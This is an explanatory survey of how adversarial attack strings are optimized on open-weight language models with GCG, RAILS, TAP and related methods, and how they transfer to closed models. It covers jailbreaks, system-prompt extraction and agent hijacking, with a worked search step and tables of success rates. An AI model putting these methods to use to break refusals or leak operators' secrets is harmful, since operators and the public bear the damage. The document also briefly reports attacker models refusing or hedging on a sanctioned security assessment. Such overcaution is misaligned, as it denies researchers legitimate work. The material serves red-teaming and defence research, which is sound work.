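# Transfer of optimized attack strings from open-weight to closed language models

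## System prompts, closed models and what it means for an attack to transfer

A transfer attack on a language model is an attack that someone develops on one model and then uses on another. Attackers do this because the companies that sell the strongest models only let customers send text and read the answers, while anyone can download a public model and inspect its internals as it runs. That access makes it easier to search for harmful inputs, so an attacker can run an automated search on a public model and then try the result on a commercial one.

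Suppose a shop runs its customer-service assistant on a closed commercial model. The shop's system prompt, which precedes every conversation, includes a staff discount code and an instruction never to reveal it. A user wants the code but can't access the commercial model's weights, so they download an open-weight model and give it imitation system prompts with invented codes. They then run a program that keeps changing a short piece of text, which may end up looking like gibberish, until the open-weight model responds to it by repeating the code in its prompt. The user pastes this text into the shop's chat window. If the shop's assistant prints the staff code, the attack has transferred.

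*PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) optimized four queries on Llama-2, a public model from Meta, and sent them to 50 real applications on Poe, a platform where outside developers publish chat assistants. The researchers did not know which model each application used. They recovered the developer's instructions exactly, ignoring punctuation, from 68% of the applications, compared with 20% using queries written by hand.

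The test differs from the shop example. Hui and colleagues chose applications whose instructions were public so that they could check the answers. Developers on Poe can also keep instructions secret by switching on a setting, which doesn't require telling the model to keep them secret. The 68% therefore measures how often the applications copied out their instructions, and doesn't show how often a string overcomes an explicit order not to reveal them. Some of the applications may also have run on Llama-2 itself, so it is unclear how often the strings were tested on a different model.

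### What a model computes, and who can see it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token on the basis of those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, to an input x is therefore a product:

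P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In the shop example, x is the shop's instructions followed by the user's text, and y is a response that contains the code. The attacker wants user text that makes P(y | x) large.

The model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) adjusted during training, determine these probabilities. Someone who has the weights can also compute gradients. A gradient estimates how much the probability of the desired response would rise or fall if the numbers that represent an input token shifted slightly, so it suggests which replacements to try. Without gradients, the attacker has to guess among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position. An attack string is text that an automated search produces and an attacker adds to a model's input to make the model break an instruction or a safety rule. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient),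 the 2023 method behind much of this research, uses gradients to choose token replacements in the attack string.

How much of this an attacker can see varies. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of how researchers test defences, distinguish three levels of access:

- **Weights and gradients.** The attacker has the whole model, can watch its internal states and can compute any gradient. Researchers call this white-box access.
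- **Queries that return probabilities.** The attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the model's scores for all possible next tokens. If a changed string made the forbidden answer slightly more likely, the attacker can tell, even when the answer is still a refusal.
- **Queries that return text only.** A refusal that came close to being an answer looks the same as a firm one.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), instead classifies attackers by what they know about the system, in definitions written for predictive AI. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may still send queries, and those queries may return confidence scores. Gray-box attackers cover a range between black-box and white-box, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. A reader therefore can't tell from the term "black-box" alone whether an attacker saw probabilities.

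An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so everyone has the first level of access to it. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through its provider's product or programming interface, which gives them the second level at best. The attacker in a transfer attack has full access to the source model, which many papers call the surrogate, and very little access to the target, sometimes none. *Learning to Inject* (2026) assumes that attackers in realistic deployments cannot observe the outcome, so they have to optimize on surrogate models and surrogate tasks and send whatever they find. Its own transfer experiments use GPT-5-nano, a closed model, as the source, so a source need not be open-weight, although computing gradients does require the weights.

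### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

The model receives the shop's instruction and the user's attack string as one sequence of tokens. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the software around a model joins all messages into this sequence and puts special markers between them to show who wrote what. Only these markers separate a trusted instruction from a stranger's email, and the model processes both with the same machinery.

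OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, names the roles that these markers stand for. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the customer who builds an application on the model, and user messages from the person typing. Tool messages carry the output of a program such as a web browser, and assistant messages are the model's own. Researchers usually call the standing instructions of the operator (the business or developer that builds the product) the system prompt, even where OpenAI would class them as developer messages.

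The instruction hierarchy ranks the roles: system above developer, developer above user, user above tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, write it as a procedure. Begin with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Then go through the roles from the top. For each role i, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy its instructions, and update:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

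A lower role's instruction counts, in other words, only if some response satisfies it together with everything above it. In the example that Guo and colleagues give, the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for the PIN. After the first step only responses without the PIN remain. None of them satisfies the user, so the request drops out and the model should refuse. Had the user asked for a reply in French, plenty of the remaining responses would have qualified, and the model should have obliged. (Taken literally, the formula discards everything a user asks for as soon as one part conflicts. The sensible reading applies it one instruction at a time, so that a user who wants the PIN, in French, still gets a refusal in French.)

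This procedure does not depend on how the lower instruction is worded. Pleading, invented emergencies and strings of stray punctuation should all leave Bᵢ₋₁ unchanged. If any attack string extracts the PIN, the hierarchy has failed.

OpenAI's published order has two features that the formula lacks. The first is a root level above the system level, for rules that no message can override, such as the ban on actionable help with weapons. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this arrangement to September 2025 and mention no change to the order in later revisions, up to that of August 2026. The second is that the *Model Spec* gives tool output and quoted text no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some, and this stricter rule is the one that matters for text that attackers plant in web pages. If a web page contains a line asking language models to include a certain link in their answers,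 the request may not conflict with any higher instruction, and it would then count under the formula. Under the *Model Spec*, the model should treat the line as information about the page and leave the link out.

Developers use examples and rewards to train a model to give its system prompt precedence. People often compare this precedence to privileges in an operating system, though Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody programs it in. Because it is trained, it can fail by accident, and an adversary can make it fail on purpose. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, noted that no established method guaranteed that a model would always follow its system prompt.

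### Three goals that papers often merge

Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request that its provider trained it to refuse, such as one for help with a weapon. The text that does this is a refusal-breaking string, and the attacker is normally the user. The refusal is trained into the model's weights, so it is much the same in every product that runs on the model. The attack succeeds if the answer contains the forbidden content, however it is worded.

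Breaking an operator's rule is different, although the attacker is again the user. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a maths tutor that the operator has forbidden to give away solutions. A student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve a problem about the dimensions of a rectangular garden. The problem is harmless, so safety training does not prevent the model from solving it. The rule exists only in the text that the operator wrote for this product. If a rule protects a secret, such as a discount code, the attack must also recover the secret exactly, because a code with one wrong character does not work.

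The third goal is to hijack an agent, which is a model that can act through tools. Here the attacker is an outsider and the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent may read while working on something else. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attack succeeds if the agent takes a particular action with the right details, such as sending an email to the attacker's address. Hofer and colleagues check for this by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account after the agent has finished.

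In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), Geiping, Shu and colleagues also search for strings that make a model produce endless output and exhaust the provider's hardware.

Success at one of these goals is a reason to suspect weakness at another, but it is far from proof. There are good reasons to group the goals together. Guo and colleagues treat all three as breaches of one hierarchy, and when an operator writes a safety policy into the system prompt, a jailbreak also breaks an operator's rule. Mu and colleagues add that jailbreaks and prompt injections often share tactics. But the search that produces a string aims at a particular output. A string that gets past a refusal by making an agreeable opening more likely need not make one specific discount code more likely. Hui and colleagues found a similar limit in the search methods themselves. They took two methods built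 for breaking refusals, including GCG, and changed the objective to copying out the system prompt. On the Poe applications, these versions recovered 18% of the prompts, against 68% for the method designed for that task. They suggest this is because a jailbreak needs only the right kind of content, while a leak needs the same words in the same order.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on where its text appears. A user controls a whole message, but someone who plants text in a calendar entry controls only a fragment, surrounded by other people's words and in the role with the least authority. The kind of request matters as well, because a provider may have trained a model much harder against dangerous requests than against requests to do a student's homework, or the reverse.

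### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

Researchers who measure these attacks must also decide how much the attacker may learn from the target. The least demanding choice is a static test set, a fixed list of attack prompts that every model receives. It takes little effort to run and lets researchers compare models. Nasr and colleagues object to using it as evidence that a defence works, because the prompts were effective against some earlier model when they were published, and a defence can block all of them without blocking new attacks.

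An adaptive attacker, at the other end, changes the attack in response to the target or its defences. The automated attacker of Guo and colleagues submits a message to the current version of the model, receives a grade and revises the message, repeating this until it reaches its query limit. People also adapt their attacks. In a contest that Debenedetti and colleagues organized, teams tried to extract a secret from the system prompts of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and of Llama-2. They could chat freely with each defended model, using practice secrets, before entering a scored round with limited attempts.

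In direct transfer, the attacker makes a new string for a specific goal and can use any amount of computation on the source model, but sends the string to the target unchanged and without feedback from the target. This is stronger than using a static list, which wasn't compiled with this shop's discount code in mind, but weaker than an adaptive attack, in which the attacker can revise a string that narrowly fails.

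The same string can fall into different categories depending on which model it is used against. To build their static evaluation set, Guo and colleagues run their adaptive attacker against one version of the model and freeze the prompts it finds. Those prompts are an adaptive attack on that version but a fixed list for every other model that receives them.

"Transfer" can also mean that a string works with a new system prompt. The user who attacks the shop does not know the shop's instructions, so the string has to work with a system prompt that was not used in the search, as well as on a different model. Attackers therefore look for universal strings, which are single strings meant to work across many requests or tasks. A string can work across tasks and still fail on a different model, and a paper that reports good transfer between tasks may have used the same model for the search and the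 tests.

An adaptive attacker can start by sending the transferred string, so a competent one would succeed at least as often as direct transfer does, given the same number of tries. A high direct-transfer rate therefore shows that the model is weak. A better attacker may still get through when the rate is low, because a low rate shows only that these particular strings from these source models failed.

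The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its stated goal. The two can differ widely when each test case allows several attempts, so it is worth checking how many tries a rate is based on. The user in the shop's chat window needs to get the code only once. If attempts are independent, a string that works 10% of the time has about a 34% chance of working at least once in four tries. Hui and colleagues sent four queries to each application and combined the answers. Hofer and colleagues report both the success rate of a single attempt and the chance that at least one of four succeeds.

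## How an attack string is found on an open-weight model

Many methods for finding attack strings derive from GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They built it to jailbreak models by adding an attack string directly after the user's request.

### What the search aims for

To measure how close a string is to working, Zou and colleagues score how likely it makes the model to begin its reply with a chosen opening. If the request is for a phishing email, the opening would be something like "Sure, here is a phishing email". They reason that a model whose reply has started by agreeing will probably go on to give the answer. Scoring a complete harmful answer would be awkward, because a model could answer the same request in many ways and the attacker can't know which one it would produce. The opening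 repeats the request because a string could make "Sure" alone more likely without getting the model to comply, for example by telling it to forget the request and tell a joke.

Let x be the request and the other text around it, s the attack string, and y\* the desired opening. The loss is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability:

L(s) = −log P(y\* | x, s) = −[log P(y\*₁ | x, s) + log P(y\*₂ | x, s, y\*₁) + …]

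A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, a probability of 50% gives 0.7, and certainty gives 0. The attacker searches for the string with the smallest loss. Because the attacker has fixed the opening in advance, computing the loss takes only one forward pass (a single run of the model over the text), and the model doesn't have to write a reply.

The search is hard because there are so many possible strings. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which makes about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. There are about 640,000 ways to change even one token in such a string.

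### One step of GCG

GCG starts from a meaningless filler string and changes one token at a time. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used in 2023, the string has 20 slots, and each step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every slot.
2. Use the gradients to predict what each possible replacement would do to the loss, and shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each slot. That makes 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
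3. Make 512 copies of the current string. In each copy, choose a slot at random and put in a random token from that slot's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the exact loss of each.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and begin the next step from there.

The prediction in step 2 is older than GCG. Inside a model, each token v corresponds to a list of numbers, its embedding eᵥ. If a slot now holds token c, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers in that slot, then

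predicted change in loss = (eᵥ − e꜀) · g

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) adapted this formula from an earlier method, HotFlip. Once the attacker has the gradient, ranking the whole vocabulary takes little compute because it requires only multiplication and addition.

The exact checks take far more compute than the gradients. A full run has 500 steps with 512 checks each, so it needs 256,000 forward passes, plus 500 gradient computations. Nasr and colleagues cite these settings when they complain that automated attacks are slow and compute-intensive. But without the shortlist, testing every one-token change would take about 640,000 forward passes per step.

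The procedure is also less exact than its name suggests. Each swap on the shortlist has only about a one in ten chance of being in the batch. The published algorithm moves to the best copy in the batch even when every copy is worse than the current string, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

### A worked step with invented numbers

Suppose the string has two slots and the vocabulary has five tokens, A to E. Each token's embedding is a single number in this example, though real embeddings contain thousands: A is 0, C is 1, E is 2, B is 4 and D is 5. The current string is A B, with a loss of 4.0, so the desired opening has a probability of about 1.8%.

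Say the gradient in slot 1 is −0.4, which means that the loss should fall by 0.4 for every unit the token moves up the line. In slot 2 the gradient is +0.3, so the loss should fall by 0.3 for every unit the token moves down. With a shortlist of two tokens per slot, there are four swaps to check:

| Swap | Distance moved | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1: A to D | 5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
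| Slot 1: A to B | 4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Slot 2: B to A | 4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Slot 2: B to C | 3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The swap that the gradient ranks highest, D in slot 1, makes the string worse. The best of the four swaps is the one it ranks lowest. GCG makes that swap, which changes the string to A C and raises the probability of the opening to about 5%.

The prediction fails because a gradient gives the slope at the current token, and the formula assumes that the slope stays the same up to the new token. This assumption is poor for long jumps, which the formula also favours. *TAO-Attack* (2026) criticises GCG for mixing up a swap's direction with its distance when ranking candidates, so that a distant token can outrank a better-aligned one. The paper's own method considers direction first.

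The exact check can correct the order of the shortlist, but it can't add tokens to it. Replacing A with E in slot 1 had a predicted loss of 3.2, which ranked third in that slot, so it wasn't shortlisted. If its exact loss were 2.7, it would have been the best swap, and GCG would have missed it in this step. GCG computes new gradients for the next step because the slope in slot 1 may be quite different now that slot 2 holds C.

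The search uses the exact loss to make its final choice, so the gradient only needs to be roughly right. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) saves time by replacing the computed gradient with a predicted one while keeping the exact loss check. Other descendants of GCG make different changes. According to *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), I-GCG changes the wording of the opening and the starting string, SlotGCG studies where to insert the tokens, and AmpleGCG trains a model on successful strings to generate more. *Breadth Beats Depth* itself runs many short searches instead of one long one.

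A more radical method lets each slot hold a blend of tokens during the search, say 60% of one and 40% of another. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) do this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*. At each step they multiply every token's share in a slot by exp(−η × its gradient), where η sets the step size, and rescale the shares to add up to one. This lets all the slots change at once. A blend can't be entered as text, so after each step they take the token with the largest share in every slot and measure the loss of the resulting string.

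The search works with tokens, but the attacker sends text, which the tokenizer may split into different tokens from the ones the search chose. Hofer and colleagues guard against this by converting the tokens to text and back after each swap, and rejecting the swap if the tokens change.

### One string for many requests and several models

The search described so far produces a string for one request on one model. To get a universal string, the attacker adds up the losses for many requests, each with its own desired opening, and looks for the one string that makes the total small. To aim for transfer, the attacker also adds up the losses over several source models:

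total loss(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ,ⱼ(s)

Here m runs over the models and j over the requests. A swap that helps with one request because of a quirk in its wording will probably do little for the others, so it contributes little to the total. Adding models should likewise filter out swaps that exploit the quirks of a single model.

Wallace and colleagues had already tried both ideas on the smaller models of 2019, averaging gradients over batches of inputs and over two models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word found this way cut a third model's accuracy on one class of examples from about 90% to under 2%, although the search had not used that model.

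Zou and colleagues used 25 requests to find a universal string. They found it worked better to start with one request and add the next only when the string succeeded on all the earlier ones. They also capped the size of each request's gradient before adding it to the rest. A universal search takes a lot of compute because every candidate may need checking on all 25 requests, or as many as 6.4 million forward passes for one source model. But the attacker only has to run it once and can then reuse the string.

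An attacker can add gradients from different models only if the models share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. The gradient for a slot has one entry per vocabulary token. If two models have the same vocabulary, entry 5,000 refers to the same piece of text in both, and the attacker can add the two numbers. Otherwise, entry 5,000 might be part of an English word in one model and a Chinese character in the other, and the lists may differ in length. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by using related models: two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, and for one string also two sizes of a similar model called Guanaco. An attacker who adds gradients is therefore likely to end up with source models that resemble each other, which is not ideal for finding a string that works on an unfamiliar model.

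### How well it worked on the source models

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has had more safety training. In the first test below, the attack succeeded only if the model output one exact harmful sentence. In the others, any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out the request counted as a success.

| What the string had to do | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
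|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact sentence | 88% | 57% |
| Break one request, with a separate search for each | 99% | 56% |
| Break the 25 requests used in a universal search | 100% | 88% |
| Break 100 other requests with the same universal string | 98% | 84% |

GCG's closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, picks one position in the string in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same batch size, it got Vicuna to produce the exact target sentence 25% of the time and Llama-2 3% of the time. A small change in the search therefore made a large difference, and a model that resists one search method may be vulnerable to a slightly better one.

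On Llama-2, the universal string succeeded on 84% of requests that weren't used to optimize it, compared with 56% for strings optimized separately for each request. Hofer and colleagues saw a much smaller gap in the same direction when they attacked agents. They suggest that optimizing over many tasks helps the search escape strings that no single swap can improve. The universal search also used far more computation, which could explain part of the gap.

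These figures are for small models from 2023. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on newer ones in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, using GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were harmful. GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. The researchers conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but the three models also come from different companies with different safety training. The search was also small, with 200 steps of 100 candidates, less than a tenth of the number tried in 2023.

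Tan and colleagues also show that the measured success rate depends heavily on how replies are scored. Many earlier studies counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". By that rule, GCG's success rate on the Qwen model would have been 93.3% instead of 62.6%.

Better search methods have since restored some of the attacks' effectiveness. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 published attack methods and had them write and test improved ones under a fixed compute budget. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the filter passed a request for help with weapons of mass destruction. The best published method succeeded on 48% of the requests and the best agent-written one on 80%. The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. Nasr and colleagues had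 called gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" in October 2025, and this improvement over published methods suggests that poor tuning was part of the reason.

### Search without gradients

An attacker might not need the gradient if the exact check contributes so much to the search's success. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) tested this in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. Their method, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. In each round, it tries 1,024 random changes to the current string, computes the loss of each resulting string and continues from the best one. A search on a single model takes 400 to 600 rounds.

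Random changes alone would make this GCG without a shortlist, but RAILS has two additions. One is a stricter loss. The ordinary loss scores each token of the desired opening as if the model had already produced the tokens before it. A string can therefore score well by making "here is" very likely after "Sure", although the model's actual reply starts with "I cannot" and never gets that far. RAILS scores the k-th token of the opening as

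ℓₖ = 100, if the model's most likely reply has already departed from the opening before token k; otherwise −log P(y\*ₖ | x, s, y\*₁, …, y\*ₖ₋₁)

This pushes the search to get the first token right, then the second, and so on. The final score weights this loss nine times as heavily as the ordinary loss.

The other addition deals with replies that begin by agreeing and then refuse anyway. RAILS saves every string it tries. After the search, it runs the 50 strings with the lowest loss and 50 more from randomly chosen rounds on the source model, and a classifier judges the complete replies. Up to 20 strings that pass go on to the final test, where a request counts as broken if any of them works.

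On Llama-2, RAILS broke 90.2% of requests, against 43.9% for GCG in figures that Nurlanov and colleagues took from earlier studies. On Llama-3 the rates were 92.7% and 9.0%. RAILS gets up to 20 tries per request in this comparison, so a second experiment on Llama-2 is more informative. There, both methods had 250,000 evaluations and 20-token strings:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RAILS in full | 80% |
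| RAILS, sending one string instead of up to 20 | 78% |
| RAILS without the stricter loss | 77% |
| RAILS without any additions, one string | 42% |
| GCG, one string | 45% |

Random search without its additions did about as well as GCG. Removing the extra tries or the stricter loss lowered the score by only two or three points, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing among the saved strings. That step doesn't require random search. GCG also evaluates about a quarter of a million strings and discards nearly all of them, and an attacker could save those and choose among them instead.

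*Claudini* gives a reason to doubt that gradients are useless. It compares 33 methods at equal compute on an artificial task, which is to make a model output ten random tokens. Averaged over five models, GCG reached a loss of 4.43 and RAILS only 13.01. The task removes what RAILS gains from judging complete replies, and it is a strange thing to ask of a model. An agreeable opening is something that a chat model writes all the time, so perhaps many different strings can bring it about and a random search will come across one. Few strings are likely to produce ten particular random tokens, and there the gradient seems to help a good deal. (In attacks on agents, Hofer and colleagues found that random proposals did about as well as gradients.)

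RAILS is useful for transfer mainly because it can combine models with different tokenizers. Each source model receives the candidate string as text, splits it with its own tokenizer and returns a loss. RAILS then adds up the losses, giving more weight to models that the string hasn't yet succeeded against. Each loss is a single number, so the losses can be added even though Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Qwen's has about 152,000.

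Strings from these combined searches succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5% for GCG's strings. The three RAILS figures come from two different sets of source models. Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen together produced the first two, but only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 raised that to 22.0% but lowered the results on the other two targets. The RAILS percentages are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests, so the difference between 12.2% and 22.0% would be four requests.

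Nurlanov and colleagues call mixing tokenizers the key driver of transfer, but their results for pairs of source models only partly support this. Strings optimized on Llama-2 and Qwen, which use different tokenizers, had a 46.3% success rate on Gemini, compared with 34.1% for Llama-2 and Vicuna, which share one. However, the rate was also 34.1% for Vicuna and Qwen, which use different tokenizers.

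### Attacks written in ordinary language

GCG and RAILS treat text as a row of slots and usually produce a jumble of word parts, brackets and bits of code. Another family of methods has a language model write the attack in sentences. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). An attacking model, which can see its earlier attempts and their results, writes several variations of a prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards the ones that look unlikely to work and scores the target model's replies to the rest. The highest-scoring prompts become the starting points for the next round.

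TAP needs only the target model's text output, so an attacker can run it on an open-weight model and transfer the result, or run it directly on a closed model as an adaptive attack. Mehrotra and colleagues ran it directly on GPT-4 and succeeded on 90% of requests, with an average of 28.8 queries per request. GCG's 256,000 forward passes would be impractical on a paid service. Without branching, when the attacking model wrote only one variation per round, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

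Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the attacking model. In *Learning to Inject*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters writes a group of strings, each string gets a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write strings like those that scored above the group's average. At first nearly every string fails, so if the reward depended only on success, the whole group would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing. The reward therefore includes a second language model's estimate of whether each new string is more likely to work than the best one so far, which means that one failed string can get a higher reward than another.

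Hofer and colleagues compared GCG and TAP by using both to attack the same calendar assistant. GCG surrounded the attacker's instruction with fragments of words and punctuation, while TAP wrote text that resembled an urgent order from an administrator. TAP was faster, taking about 0.6 hours per search against 1.5 for GCG on the same kind of graphics processor. For universal attacks, TAP took 2.4 hours and GCG took 21.9.

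Unreadable strings are easier to detect. A provider can measure a message's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model, and block anything above a threshold. Mehrotra and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer readable attacks. But real users also send odd-looking text, so the threshold can't be very strict. Nurlanov and colleagues tested a threshold that would block 5% of real user prompts. With this filter on Llama-2, GCG still succeeded 14% of the time and RAILS 38%.

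The two styles overlap somewhat, since a search over tokens can evidently find the same tricks that people use. Nurlanov and colleagues found fragments of role-play, fake code and attempts to override instructions in strings that had started as random noise. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, one of the GCG strings contained a recognizable reference to sending email.

Methods that rely on an attacking model can fail because that model refuses to help. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the attacker, 37% of searches initially ended with no attack text. They cut this to 2% by presenting the task as a security assessment and changing how the evaluator scored refusals, but more searches then ended in a politely formatted refusal. In some cases the attacking model wrote an injection but included a warning to the target that the text was malicious and should not be trusted.

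## Measured transfer of refusal-breaking strings, 2023 to 2026

An attacker can easily check whether a string works on the source model, but not whether it will work on the target. Researchers estimate the odds by measuring a transfer rate, which is the attack success rate on a model that the search never used. In the simplest version, a researcher takes n harmful requests, adds the string to each, sends each one to the target once and counts the harmful replies:

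transfer rate = harmful replies / n

Most published rates differ from this version. The same model can look twice as vulnerable, or more, depending on what a researcher counts.

### What a transfer rate depends on

Models answer some harmful requests without any attack. Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests to GPT-4 with nothing added, and it answered 8.0% of them. With the better of two strings optimized on Vicuna, it answered 34.5%. Let B be the rate without an attack and T the rate with one. If the string never triggers a refusal of something the model would have answered anyway, then the share of otherwise refused requests that it breaks is

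(T − B) / (1 − B)

For GPT-4 this is 26.5 / 92.0, or about 29%.

The correction is sometimes larger. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, found that GPT-4.1 answered 16.33% of plain harmful requests and 31.33% of those with GCG's transferred strings. The strings therefore worked on only about 18% of the requests the model would otherwise have refused. The assumption behind the formula can also fail. In the same test, jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded on 4.33% of requests, well below the 16.33% for plain requests, perhaps because a well-known jailbreak makes it more obvious that the request is harmful.

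The transfer rate also depends on whether a researcher counts strings that never worked on the source model. Suppose an attacker makes one string for each of 100 requests. Forty of the strings work on the source, and ten of those also work on the target. The transfer rate is 10% if all the strings are counted, or 25% if only the forty that worked on the source are. The 10% rate is the attacker's chance of success on a request picked in advance, while the 25% rate is better for judging how well a working string transfers.

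A low transfer rate can be misleading if the search failed on the source model. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2% success rate on GPT-4o for GCG strings optimized on Llama-3. But the strings worked for only 2% of their intended requests on Llama-3 itself, so hardly any of the strings tested on GPT-4o had worked on the source model.

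Trying several strings on each request raises the success rate, but by less when the strings work on the same requests. When Zou and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of four strings worked, the rate for GPT-4 rose from 34.5% to 46.9%. Three of the four strings had success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% on their own. If their successes had been independent, those three alone would have broken 65% of the requests. The strings mostly worked on the same requests, so some requests must be easier to break than others.

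The effect is much larger with weak strings and many tries. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a generator that produces a new string for every try. On Llama-2-13B, the share of requests that at least one string broke rose like this:

| Strings tried per request | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 15 | 48% |
| 25 | 73% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 96% |

A researcher could honestly report this attack as 5% or 96% effective. The relevant figure depends on whether the provider would notice an account that sends a hundred versions of the same harmful request.

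The measured success rate also depends on how researchers judge the replies. Tan and colleagues showed for GCG that counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success inflates the rate. The phrase test was useless on GPT-OSS-20B because the model's reasoning rarely contains such phrases.

Judges that read the content also give different results. Rajput and Subramanyam scored an existing attack on Llama-2-13B with two of them and got success rates of 28% and 65%. Judges can also undercount successful attacks. Huang and colleagues report that automated judges often miss harmful replies written in a foreign language or as code, which their own strings sometimes cause.

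### What zero successes can show

Several of the rates below are zero. If a string's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 50 requests, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. With 300 requests the limit is 1.0%, and with 388 it is 0.8%.

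This limit applies only to the tested string, on similar requests and under the same settings, and not to the method that produced it. Neither of the Vicuna strings that Zou and colleagues tested on Claude 2 worked on any of the 388 requests, so their true success rates were probably below 0.8%. A third string, which the same method produced using two more source models, worked on seven requests (1.8%). Testing one string on 388 requests gives a good estimate of that string's success rate but almost no information about other strings the method could produce.

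Strings from the same method can vary widely in how well they work. Huang and colleagues made 50 GCG strings on Llama-2, each for a different request. Only 34% of them worked on their own request, but the best one worked on 88% of the 50 requests. A researcher who tested one random string could easily have concluded that the method barely worked.

The formula also assumes that the 388 requests are independent. They come from AdvBench, a collection built by Zou and colleagues that contains duplicates. *TAO-Attack* uses a smaller selection from which earlier researchers had removed the duplicates. A request that repeats another in slightly different words adds little information, so the real limit for Claude 2 is somewhat above 0.8%.

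### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues optimized two strings on the two Vicuna models and a third on the Vicuna models and two Guanaco models together. They also joined all three into one long string. The table gives the success rates on the 388 test requests.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
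| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three strings joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These results were surprising because near-gibberish strings optimized on small public models got past the refusals of much larger commercial ones. Still, a single string failed on GPT-4 about two times in three, and almost none worked on Claude 2.

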